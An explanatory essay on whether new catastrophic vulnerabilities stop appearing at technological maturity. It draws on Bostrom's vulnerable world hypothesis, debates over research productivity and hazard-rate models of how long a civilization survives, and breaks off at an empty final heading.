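# Technological maturity and whether new catastrophic vulnerabilities eventually stop appearing

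## What would it mean for dangerous discoveries to stop?

Technological maturity is a hypothetical state in which a civilization has nearly all the important capabilities that any possible technology could give it. The term appears mostly in philosophical writing about the long-term future. Research may continue after maturity, but it no longer changes much about what people can do. Because new technologies bring new dangers, such as nuclear weapons, some writers conclude that new dangers should stop appearing at maturity and that defenses can then catch up with the old ones. Others think that some dangers have no defense, or that attackers keep an advantage however advanced everybody becomes.

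The usual definition of technological maturity comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A note in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, reusing wording from his 2013 work, defines it as having capabilities that afford "a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum" that is feasible in the long run. A civilization could therefore be mature with many things still undiscovered, provided that none of them would add much to its productivity or control. But a discovery that adds almost nothing to a civilization's total control over nature might still add a lot to one person's ability to kill. The definition also doesn't include safety. Whether a civilization would ever reach maturity is a separate question, which Bostrom addresses in his technological completion conjecture.

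### The urn and the black ball

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Each ball is an idea, discovery or technology, including ideologies and ways of organizing institutions. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and the rest various shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot un-invent a technology, so a drawn ball cannot be put back.

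Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction after reading that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". Physicists later established that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have found it on their own, and he could not have warned them properly without revealing it. The government could have closed the physics departments, but the physicists would then have had time to guess at the reason. It could have confiscated glass and batteries, but fragments of glass would have remained for years. In Bostrom's optimistic version, nihilists, extortionists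 and the curious destroy many cities, and the survivors live under strict surveillance without glass or electricity. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can put a bomb together, and the knowledge would still be available to anyone who rebuilt civilization.

The energy involved doesn't rule this out. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) estimates that a one-kilotonne explosion releases a little over 4 trillion joules, roughly $50,000 of electricity at wholesale prices. The American B83 bomb was cheaper, at about $8,000 per kilotonne in 2023 dollars. Nuclear weapons have stayed out of most hands because fissile material is hard to get.

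Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, also describes an imaginary planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to break carbon dioxide down and use its oxygen. Anyone who learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the planet's surface alight. The example is a decent illustration of how a civilization could be one discovery away from ruin without suspecting it. It isn't evidence about Earth, because the planet is fictional and Nielsen did only basic checks on the chemistry.

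The urn misleads in some respects, as Bostrom concedes. Researchers usually have clues about what they are about to find, whereas nobody can predict the color of a ball. Inventions also depend on one another (no society flies jets while still using flint axes), and many competing researchers draw from the urn at once. More important here is Nielsen's argument that the destructive power of a technology depends on its surroundings. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-retardant materials, fire brigades and building laws, and whether a molecule sets off a pandemic depends partly on what existing immune systems can handle. If he is right, a ball does not have a fixed color, and a gray one could darken years after someone drew it, even if no one drew another.

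### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Loosely put, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact version is that if technological development continues, civilization will at some point gain capabilities that make its own devastation "extremely likely", unless it has by then sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 percent in world output that lasts for over a decade. As a share of population, 15 percent is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu, and world output fell by an estimated 15 percent or less in the Great Depression. Bostrom set the threshold well short of extinction because he wanted to know when a danger would be bad enough to justify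 drastic remedies. He also mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis, in which the default outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or permanent damage to humanity's potential. The distinction matters for technological maturity because a civilization could go through several devastations and still reach it.

The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now, and it has three features:

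1. Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or a small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
2. Limited global governance. No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, particularly where states see their vital security interests at stake.
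3. Diverse motives. Many people and states act for money, power, status or convenience, and a few actors, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Maturity might change the last of these. In *Deep Utopia*, a book about what would give life meaning if technology had solved every practical problem, Bostrom (2024) writes that human nature becomes "entirely malleable" at technological maturity. A civilization that remade everybody's motives would have no apocalyptic residual, but somebody would have to remake the motives of even the people who least wanted it.

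Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, but adds that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false, given the available evidence. *How vulnerable is the world?*, a version of the argument for general readers by Bostrom and van der Merwe, takes the same position. Civilization would not necessarily be doomed if the hypothesis were true, because the hypothesis makes an exception for a world with far stronger policing and global governance, which might survive a black ball. Bostrom admits that such powers bring serious dangers of their own.

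### Types of vulnerability

Easy nukes are what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that devastation is extremely likely. The danger comes from the "apocalyptic residual", the people who can't be deterred from using it. Bostrom finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, or over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. A technology that is harder to use can be just as dangerous if it is more destructive. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. But if the same five people could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom expects civilization would last only a few years.

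Persuasion would do little to reduce this risk. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because the number of attackers a future technology would require is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of attackers is a shift of about 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the uncertainty is spread evenly over three to six orders of magnitude, halving changes the outcome in only 5 to 10 percent of cases.

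In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so, even if they aren't fanatics. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s, both Cold War superpowers could count on being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack, largely because submarines were so hard to find. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first would have fared far better. Both sides would have known this, and fear alone could have started a war.

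In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do a little of the damage. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions would warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3. He guesses that a personal gain of less than 1 percent of income might be enough to get half the world's population to do something whose combined effect ruins everyone.

The remaining type, Type-0, is an accident. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute. Bostrom argues that it was lucky the mistake was in the second calculation rather than the first. He applies the label only to cases of bad luck in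 which even well-coordinated people would have gone ahead, believing that the benefits outweighed the risks.

An end to invention would remove most Type-0 accidents, since their danger lies in trying something for the first time. The other types do not depend on novelty. A bomb made of glass and a battery would still be just as easy to build a thousand years after its discovery. Incentives can also worsen without any new weapon. Bostrom suggests that population growth might one day make farmland worth conquering again, which would raise the odds of a war with weapons that states already have.

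### Vulnerabilities that open, close or stay open

A vulnerability may eventually end. In the easy nukes story, it begins when somebody discovers the easy way to make nuclear bombs, and it ends when some later technology makes it reasonably affordable to stop nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage. It can also end if civilization regresses so far that nobody can make the bombs, although the vulnerability might remain if there is a leftover stockpile. If no protective technology is possible and no regress occurs, the world becomes permanently vulnerable. Bostrom thinks protection against nuclear weapons may be impossible.

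He distinguishes closing a vulnerability from stabilizing the world against it. Stabilizing means changing the semi-anarchic condition enough to prevent the catastrophe while the dangerous capability remains. The world stays stable only as long as the policing or governance continues to work.

Bostrom also allows for dangers where "destruction has the advantage even at technological maturity". He mentions this possibility in only half a sentence, but he attached his definition of maturity to that same sentence, so he did not assume that a mature civilization would be safe.

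As an opposite to Bostrom's hypothesis, Nielsen proposes the Friendly World Hypothesis, that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even if it stays in the semi-anarchic condition. He says that he implicitly believed this for most of his life, but that the last hundred years of science have made him doubt it. He chose not to define it as the negation of Bostrom's claim, and he regards the two as ends of a continuum. Both could be true, because Bostrom's threshold is devastation and Nielsen's is the end of civilization. For example, a world whose worst technology reliably killed a fifth of humanity, and never more, would satisfy both.

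### From an end of invention to safety

The hopeful view of maturity differs from both of these. It can accept that the world is vulnerable now, and that worse discoveries may follow, because it treats the danger as a phase. The phrase "time of perils", which goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, describes a phase in which a civilization has gained the means to destroy itself and has not yet learned to live with them. The philosopher Toby Ord similarly says in a 2019 talk, *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, that humanity has the power to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom to make sure that it doesn't. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord says this phase should be followed by existential security, a state in which the risk of existential catastrophe "is low and stays low". Staying low is the more demanding condition because, as the forum post *What is existential security* explains,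 even a very low yearly risk makes catastrophe almost certain in the end if it never falls.

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for the research organization Forethought, explains why maturity might end the phase. Once society has discovered essentially everything it could discover, he writes, there will be "no upheavals from new technological developments". He expects change to slow even before then, as fewer possible innovations remain.

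MacAskill, though, uses this claim about upheaval to answer the objection that the effects of efforts to improve the far future will fade over time, not to argue that the future will be safe. He replies that values and power arrangements could soon become extremely persistent, for reasons that include the end of technological disruption, AI-enforced institutions, rulers who do not die, and the concentration of power in one global hegemon. The arrangement that persists might well be a dictatorship, which he thinks would be an especially bad outcome. His argument also leaves open the possibility that two hostile powers threaten each other with existing weapons for as long as the arrangement lasts. A crisis or a mistake could still upset that balance, even if no new weapon would.

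MacAskill discusses a world in which defending is much easier than attacking, but as a separate condition. He writes that a balance of power could last if technology favors defense both up to and at maturity. He thinks this is plausible for star systems after widespread space settlement. He also notes that the defender's advantage has always been temporary so far, as new means of attack overcame both castles and trenches.

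To get from an end of invention to lasting safety, then, the hopeful view needs four claims:

1. Important discoveries run out.
2. Once they have run out, no vulnerability appears by another route.
3. Every danger that civilization has found by then has a defense, and people can actually deploy it.
4. Civilization survives until all this is in place.

Any of these could be false while the others are true. Nielsen doubts that discovery can ever be complete, because there are so many possible arrangements of matter that no amount of intelligence or computing power could search them all. That does not quite contradict the claim that *important* discoveries run out, since maturity in Bostrom's sense requires only capabilities close to the maximum. But a mature civilization might still have overlooked something small and lethal. Even with the urn empty, a vulnerability could open because the surroundings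 of an old technology changed, for example if a population lost its immunity or a state let its defenses decay. And in a civilization that had already discovered everything, easy nukes would be a permanent vulnerability unless somebody had found a defense that was affordable and quick enough to put in place.

Even if dangerous discoveries stop at technological maturity, civilization has to survive the ones made before then. MacAskill expects advanced AI to drive society through many of the relevant technologies within years or decades, and he names widely accessible bioweapons among the discoveries that could cause a catastrophe along the way. Bostrom observes that the order of arrival matters even if every possible technology will eventually be developed. If a weapon arrives before the technology that protects against it, civilization has to rely on other countermeasures or luck in the interval,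 which it avoids if the protection comes first.

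## Can a civilization run out of discoveries, and would that end new vulnerabilities?

The hope that new vulnerabilities will eventually stop appearing starts from the claim that important discoveries run out. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) formulates the idea behind this claim as the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them.

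The conjecture is about where technology ends up, whatever route it takes. Funders can speed up one capability and delay another, but Bostrom expects the neglected one to arrive anyway. Somebody may reach it indirectly, or better instruments and understanding may make the direct route easy enough to need only a tiny effort. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives the example of Leonardo da Vinci, who imagined flight by airscrew a few centuries before helicopters. Another is Charles Babbage, who conceived a mechanical programmable calculator in the 1820s, most of which engineers had built by 1991. These examples are all ideas that worked out, and nobody can list the possible technologies that no one ever thought of.

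Bostrom points out that the conjecture could be false in two ways. A physically possible technology might be too difficult for anyone to develop, however long they tried. Or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed, even though research in general continued.

He discusses both obstacles when he asks whether technology might level off not far above its present level, and he finds neither very likely. A technology that is difficult only because it takes many steps, each of them feasible, will take a long time but will arrive. A permanent barrier would have to be something else, such as an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors and that engineers cannot build by trial and error or test in parts. A refusal to develop the technology would have to cover every country and every underground movement, and last for tens of thousands of years. Sandberg's survey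 of past bans doesn't suggest that people are good at this. None of the bans he looked at was completely effective, but he finds that bans can work when the equipment is large, expensive and visible, when hardly anybody wants the technology (human reproductive cloning, for instance), or when one authority controls it. They tend to fail when people can develop a technology cheaply and out of sight.

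If the conjecture is true, it applies to dangerous capabilities too. Sandberg infers that future civilizations will have very dangerous technologies and will not survive long if they manage them badly. Anyone who hopes that new vulnerabilities will eventually stop appearing has to accept this, because that would happen only after every dangerous capability had arrived.

### Physical limits

Physics gives a more direct reason to expect a ceiling on capabilities than the completion conjecture, which leaves open whether the list of capabilities is finite. As Sandberg notes, the expansion of the universe limits how much matter any civilization can reach, and the likely decay of protons limits how long it can use that matter.

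Energy use cannot keep growing at 2 percent a year for more than a few thousand years. Humanity uses roughly 2 × 10^13 watts, and the Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26, or 20 trillion times as much. At 2 percent growth, energy use would match the Sun's entire output in about 1,550 years. Some 1,300 years later it would match the output of 100 billion such stars, about as many as there are in the galaxy. The galaxy is around 100,000 light-years across, so nobody could have reached most of those stars by then.

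Computation has limits too. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat at room temperature. Reversible computers avoid erasing information, so they could in principle release much less heat, but they would still have to erase some information to correct errors.

These limits are good evidence that the scale of what a civilization can do will stop growing. They are much weaker evidence that discovery will stop, because people could keep finding new uses for a fixed supply of energy. New dangers could also keep appearing. Releasing a pathogen takes almost no energy, so a civilization could invent new pathogens long after its energy supply stopped growing.

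### Falling research productivity

Economists have looked for signs that discovery is already getting harder. The best-known evidence comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a working paper that the *American Economic Review* published in 2020. They treat economic growth as the product of two things:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

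Research productivity is growth divided by the number of researchers, so it falls if growth stays about the same while the number of researchers rises. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measured growth in the United States by total factor productivity, the part of output that increases in labor and capital do not explain. It estimated the number of researchers by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the earnings of highly educated workers. Between the 1930s and the early 2000s, that number rose by a factor of 23 and research productivity fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. Most of the fall comes from the rise in the number of researchers, since growth slowed by less than a factor of 2.

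Research productivity also fell in most of the individual fields examined. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as it had in the early 1970s. Productivity fell for corn, soybean and wheat yields, and for progress against cancer and heart disease, but rose on one of the two measures for cotton.

The title "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is slightly broader than the paper's method supports. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a constant percentage, so researchers who added the same absolute amount every year would appear to be getting less productive. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title.

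Nor does getting harder mean coming to an end, a point that the draft essay *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* makes about economic growth. The mathematics bears this out. In a type of model that Bloom and colleagues consider broadly consistent with their evidence, the level of technology A grows according to

growth rate of A = α × S / A^β

where S is research effort, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. They estimate β at 3.4 for the whole economy. If S never changes, A still rises forever, only more and more slowly. Starting from a growth rate g, it doubles after (2^β − 1)/(βg) years. With g at 1.5 percent, the first doubling takes about 190 years, compared with 46 if growth had stayed constant. The second takes about 2,000 years and the third about 21,000. Nobody should trust an estimate from 85 years of American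 data that far into the future. But the calculation shows that a civilization could look finished to everybody living in it and still be discovering things.

Research effort might also rise a great deal if advanced AI speeds up invention as much as MacAskill expects in his essay for Forethought. Bostrom was more cautious in his 2009 paper about whether intelligence could keep improving itself, because the easiest improvements come first. Progress would take off only if intelligence grew faster than the difficulty of each further improvement. Either way, AI would change how soon discoveries arrived but would not, on its own, determine whether they run out.

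In the main recent reply, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026), Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues dispute the evidence itself. They argue that economic growth is a poor measure of ideas, since regulation or market structure can hold growth back while ideas keep coming. They instead counted patents, matched to Census records of American private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of research spending fell among publicly traded companies but rose across firms as a whole. At the start of the period, a 1 percent rise in a firm's research spending was associated with 0.26 percent more patents, and by 2016 with 0.48 percent more, though they do not claim that the spending caused the patents. Growth in a firm's patents also remained a good predictor of growth in its sales per worker, which is some evidence that the patents hadn't just become more trivial. The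 decline was in growth from other sources. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* makes a similar case, arguing that markets have become worse at turning breakthroughs into productivity.

Fort and colleagues admit that patents cover only some ideas, and that the others may matter more and be getting harder to find. The dispute is therefore still open, but it has limited bearing on the question of danger because neither side measures dangerous discoveries. A cheap new poison adds nothing to total factor productivity. It may not appear among the patents either, because Sandberg notes that American law has since 1952 allowed the government to keep inventions secret when publishing them would harm national security.

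### Endless combinations and endless problems

There are also theoretical reasons to doubt that discoveries run out. The economist Martin Weitzman, in his 1998 paper *Recombinant Growth*, modeled new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders create new varieties by crossing existing ones. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs, and two hundred make 19,900, so doubling the stock of ideas roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Successful pairs become new ideas that can be paired in turn, and in the long run there are far more possible combinations than anybody can try. In Weitzman's model, the limit on growth is the capacity to turn promising combinations into something usable.

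His argument suggests that a civilization would always have a huge backlog of combinations that nobody had tried. It doesn't show that those combinations are important. Most are presumably worthless, and an endless list might contain only a limited number that matter.

The physicist David Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that solving a problem always leads to new and better problems, so the growth of knowledge need never end. He also holds that every physical transformation is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable with the right knowledge. This resembles the completion conjecture, except that Deutsch does not expect anyone ever to have all of that knowledge. If he is right, new dangers will keep arriving, and although people can in principle solve each one, nothing guarantees that they will do so in time.

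One objection to Deutsch comes from a remark Bostrom makes about cyclical theories of history. A closed system with a finite number of possible states must eventually either settle into one of them or start repeating itself. If a civilization can only reach a finite amount of matter and energy, the number of things it can know is presumably finite too. That would rule out infinite knowledge, but it would not show that important discoveries stop after a thousand years or a million.

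### Capabilities on demand

Sandberg accepts that nobody will ever build everything. The number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, so even some fairly simple machines will never exist. For example, there are about 10^90 possible DNA strands of 150 letters, but only about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

He calls this an "uninteresting complaint". He cares whether an advanced civilization has every significant capability, or could get a missing one when it needed or wanted it. Similarly, a workshop with a good 3D printer doesn't lack a bracket just because it hasn't printed it yet.

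This answers Weitzman well, because maturity does not require a civilization to try every combination. It only partly answers Deutsch, who could reply that people cannot ask for a capability that nobody yet has the concepts to describe. Still, maturity in Sandberg's sense seems possible even if discovery in the widest sense never ends.

Sandberg says that just one person or a small group might need or want a capability, and that achieving technological ends has generally become easier and more widespread over time. In a mature civilization, the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves, might therefore also be able to get machines that don't yet exist built on demand. Even if no new capability ever appeared, new vulnerabilities could still arise in at least three ways.

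### New designs for old capabilities

A capability is something people can do, such as making a virus with any genome they choose. A design is one specific way of using a capability, such as a particular genome. A civilization could run out of new capabilities and still have an almost unlimited number of designs left to find, including new pathogens and new ways of breaking into computers.

Nuclear weapons are a real example of a new design changing what an old capability requires. Nielsen recounts how Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, told the writer John McPhee that he knew a way to make a crude bomb so simple that he did not want to describe it. The physicist Peter Zimmerman read the interview and then came up with a design himself. People could already build nuclear bombs by then, but a simpler design meant that a bomb-maker would need less skill, although plutonium would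 have been as hard to get as before.

Some people doubt that simple, catastrophic designs exist because they think nature would already have stumbled on them. Nielsen thinks this argument has some force but leaves out the difference between chance and design. He uses the example of ice-nine, a fictional form of ice in a Kurt Vonnegut novel that freezes any water it touches. According to the argument, if ice-nine were easy to make, chance would have produced it by now and we would not exist. But in billions of years, random events on Earth have tried only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange water molecules, and somebody who understood water well would not search at random.

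Sandberg's answer also assumes that people can find a design once they want it, which may not be true of every design. Nielsen mentions a class of mathematical problems called NP-complete, whose proposed solutions are easy to check. Many practical cases are much easier than the worst ones, but nobody knows a method that finds solutions quickly in every case, and he expects no foreseeable computer to overcome this. If a lethal design were similarly hard to find, a mature civilization might search for a million years without success. Somebody might then find it by luck, and others could copy it at once. Such a discovery would matter as much for safety as a new capability.

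Maturity could close this gap where a defense works against a whole class of designs. A good enough air filter stops airborne viruses that nobody has designed yet. But a vaccine usually protects against one virus or a few related ones, so each sufficiently different virus could open a new vulnerability, at least briefly. The civilization would then have to find and distribute a defense before the attack had done its damage, and even with every important capability, it might not do so fast enough. Software flaws pose the same problem, although programmers can sometimes remove them for good.

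### Old technologies in new surroundings

A new vulnerability can also appear without a new invention, if the circumstances around an old technology change. Nielsen at first thought that "recipes for ruin", his term for simple instructions that could end humanity or cause a worldwide catastrophe, depended only on the laws of physics and a civilization's level of technology. He later decided that they also depend on accidents of history, including what people happen to be immune to.

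Smallpox, for example, was already ancient when European ships carried it to the Americas, where it killed enormous numbers of people who had no immunity. The contact between populations was new. Sandberg observes that vaccines could have come before long-range sea voyages, which would have prevented massive pandemics in the New World. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Because eradication made routine vaccination unnecessary, most people alive today have never had the vaccine, and an outbreak would probably spread more easily now than in 1960.

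Maturity would remove one large source of such changes, because much of what surrounds a technology is other technology, which by then would have stopped changing in important ways. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill also argues that societies become more resilient as technology advances, and that people could eventually predict and manage almost any environmental risk, including disease.

That seems plausible for what people would be *able* to do. But populations would still move and mix, viruses would still evolve, and governments would still look for savings. Each change could make some old capability dangerous again, and a mature civilization would have a very long list of old capabilities to check. So maturity could close this gap, but only if people kept up their checks and precautions indefinitely. Governments would be tempted to stop funding a precaution against something that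 nobody had seen for 10,000 years.

### Fragility without a weapon

The remaining gap is fragility, which can grow without a new design or an attacker. In his 2020 paper *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, the risk researcher David Manheim argues that a certain kind of complexity makes societies fragile, and that this fragility may be an inevitable result of technological development. He treats fragile worlds as one type of Bostrom's vulnerable worlds. For example, a city that runs its water, heating, payments and food deliveries on a single electricity grid is richer than a town with wells and wood stoves but would lose much more in a long blackout.

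Bostrom's 2009 paper cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* that adding safeguards to complex systems often backfires, because the added complexity gives parts more ways to interact unexpectedly. Bostrom gives the example of a site that hires more security staff, which increases the chance that an attacker can recruit one of them.

Bostrom doubts that complexity will stop technology from advancing, partly because he thinks it unclear that the most advanced technologies would need a more complex society than today's. He was writing about stagnation, but the point also counts against Manheim. If a mature civilization could give each settlement the means to make its own food, energy and medicine, a failure in one place would not have to spread to the rest. Such a civilization could choose how complex to be, so it would not inevitably be fragile.

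Maturity would also let engineers work with the same systems for centuries. Many faults come to light only when something fails, so engineers would have time to find and fix the common ones. They would be less likely to find faults that appear only when several rare events coincide, since each such fault might show up once or never.

The incentives are more worrying, because spare capacity, stockpiles and backup systems cost money, and a company or state that does without them can undercut its rivals as long as nothing goes wrong. Today a company can also get ahead by inventing something. Once nothing important was left to invent, cutting costs would be one of the few ways to gain an advantage, so the pressure to run without reserves might well grow. A mature civilization could make itself robust, but someone would have to require all competitors to pay for it.

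## How fast must the risk fall for long survival to be likely?

If vulnerabilities can still appear after the important discoveries have run out, a mature civilization will face some risk of catastrophe. Even if that risk is very small, it must keep falling fast enough for the civilization to be likely to last millions of years.

The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe in a period, such as a century, given that civilization has survived up to that period. To last for many periods, a civilization has to get through every one of them, so the chances multiply:

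chance of surviving n periods = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × ... × (1 − hₙ)

Here h₁ is the hazard rate in period 1, h₂ the rate in period 2, and so on. As n grows, the product levels off above zero if every hazard rate is below 1 and the sum of all the rates is finite. Otherwise it falls towards zero.

Since the chance of surviving a period, 1 − h, is never more than e^(−h), the chance of surviving every period is never more than e^(−total), which is zero if the total grows without limit. If the total is finite, the hazard rates after some point add up to less than one half. The chance of a catastrophe after that point can't exceed their sum, so a civilization that gets that far will more likely than not last forever. It has some chance of getting that far, because it only has to survive a finite number of periods, none of them certain to be fatal.

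Physics probably rules out surviving forever, but the total hazard also matters over shorter periods. Survival through a period is more likely than not if the hazard rates over that period add up to less than about 0.7. For an even chance of lasting a billion years, a constant hazard rate would have to be about 1 in 14 million per century.

### Worked cases

Suppose that Bostrom's urn of inventions holds 1,000 balls, that each has a 0.1 percent chance of being black, and that balls already drawn do no further harm. The hazard rates add up to 1, and the chance of surviving all 1,000 draws is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. If the urn never runs out, the chance falls to about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000 draws and keeps falling towards zero. A finite urn of 10,000 such balls would also leave a chance of only about 1 in 22,000, so the urn's size matters as well as whether it is finite.

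Suppose that the risk falls to 0.01 percent a century and stays there. That is far below Ord's estimate of a one in six risk of existential catastrophe this century, and it gives civilization a half-life of about 690,000 years. After 10 million years, the chance of survival is again about 1 in 22,000.

Natural risks alone might set a floor of roughly that size. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) infer from the long survival of the genus *Homo* that the yearly chance of natural extinction is probably below 1 in 870,000, or about 0.0115 percent a century. The true rate could be much lower, and a mature civilization could presumably reduce it further. They give no bound for dangers our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear or biological warfare.

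A hazard rate that keeps falling may still not fall fast enough to make long survival likely. Suppose it starts at 20 percent per century and falls as 1/t, reaching 10 percent in century 2, 2 percent in century 10 and 0.2 percent in century 100. After 200,000 years it drops below the 0.01 percent floor. The sum of the rates over all centuries is still infinite, because each doubling of the civilization's age adds about the same amount to it. Each doubling also removes about 13 percent of the remaining chance of survival. If the hazard rate falls as 1/t² instead, each doubling adds only about half as much as the one before, and the sum is finite.

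| Hazard rate per century | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 1 million years | Survives 1 billion years | Survives forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, constant | 11% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0 |
| 0.01%, constant | 99.9% | 37% | almost 0 | 0 |
| 20% divided by t | 54% | 14% | 3% | 0 |
| 20% divided by t² | 72% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Long survival can be unlikely even if the hazard rates for all future centuries add up to a finite total. If the rate starts at 20 percent per century and falls by 1 percent of its value each century (to 19.8 percent, then about 19.6), the total is finite, but the chance of surviving forever is less than one in a billion. If the rate halves every century instead, the chance is about 65 percent.

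In Bloom and colleagues' growth model, a constant research effort makes the growth rate of technology fall as 1/t in the long run. If every doubling of technology carried the same risk, the annual risk would also fall as 1/t, and the chance of survival would sink toward zero even though progress became imperceptibly slow. The decline would take a very long time, because on their estimates technology would double only seven times in the next billion years. A 20 percent risk per doubling would still leave a 21 percent chance of surviving that long. Nobody knows whether risk tracks growth in this way, but slower discovery doesn't by itself guarantee safety.

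### Step risks and state risks

The urn calculation included only the danger of drawing a ball, not the danger of living with it afterwards. Bostrom separates the two in his book *Superintelligence*. As the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains, a step risk comes from making a transition, and its size doesn't generally depend on how long the transition takes. A state risk comes from being in some condition, so it accumulates the longer the condition lasts. Asteroids are a state risk, because the chance of one hitting Earth is higher over the next two centuries than over the next century.

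If the urn is finite, discovery poses a limited series of step risks, which would end when discovery ends. But the balls people have already drawn remain available, and that is a state risk. Suppose that each of the 1,000 balls, once drawn, carries a one-in-a-million chance per century that somebody uses it to destroy civilization. When the urn is empty, the combined hazard rate is about 0.1 percent per century, which gives civilization a half-life of about 69,000 years. This risk would continue until people found protection against the old dangers or put them out of reach.

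The EA Forum entry seems too quick to infer that most existential risk is step risk. Its argument is that natural risks tend to be state risks, human-made risks tend to be step risks, and human-made risks are much larger. But some human-made risks are state risks. The danger of nuclear war has accumulated for as long as nuclear arsenals have existed, and a pathogen that anybody could make would also be a state risk.

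### When many people could end civilization

The physician John Sotos modeled a state risk of this kind in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), a paper that appeared in a journal in 2019. His model has two parameters. E is the number of individuals, groups or states with the means to end civilization, and P is the chance per year that any one of them uses those means, whether on purpose or by accident. He assumes that E and P stay constant, that the actors behave independently, and that the first use always succeeds. The chance that civilization is still there after y years is then

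C(y) = (1 − P)^(E × y)

which is the survival product with a constant hazard rate of roughly E × P a year. The median lifetime is about 0.7/(EP) years, and the mean is slightly less than 1/(EP).

Sotos puts E at about 2 today, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. A median lifetime of 1,000 years then requires P to be no more than 0.035 percent. He worries that biotechnology will make E much larger. In PubMed, a database of medical research, he found over 1.5 million names on papers about genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015, and about 180,000 of them appeared on five or more papers. If a million people could end civilization, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in any given year, the median lifetime would be about 700 years, but the chance of catastrophe would reach 1 percent within 10 years. If E grew by 1 percent a year, a median of 600 years would fall to about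 190.

These figures depend on P, which nobody has measured. The PubMed count is also a very loose guide to E, because publishing on genetic techniques takes far less ability than making a civilization-ending pathogen and releasing it effectively. Sotos concedes that far fewer people engineer organisms. Still, his values for P don't look especially pessimistic. If Bostrom's apocalyptic residual makes up one person in a million, and is as common among researchers as among everyone else, a group of 180,000 researchers would have about a 16 percent chance of including at least one member of it. If all of them had the means, civilization would have slightly less than an even chance of surviving four generations of researchers.

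Sotos argues that E could stay above zero for thousands of years even if people develop a defense against each attack, because one danger may follow another. If there are a million possible attacks, and each takes a year to counter, civilization remains exposed for a million years. The list of attacks is finite, but with EP at 0.001 a year, the hazard rates would add up to 1,000 by the time it ran out, so survival that long would be very unlikely.

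Sotos also uses the model to explain why we see no other civilizations. After about 80 median lifetimes, he calculates, only one civilization in 10^24 would survive, and the visible universe has about 10^24 stars. This argument is the weakest part of the paper because it requires every civilization to have the same E and P. If just one civilization in a million reduced either number to zero, about one in a million would survive, which is 10^18 times as many as he predicts.

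### Why high risk now makes the future worth less

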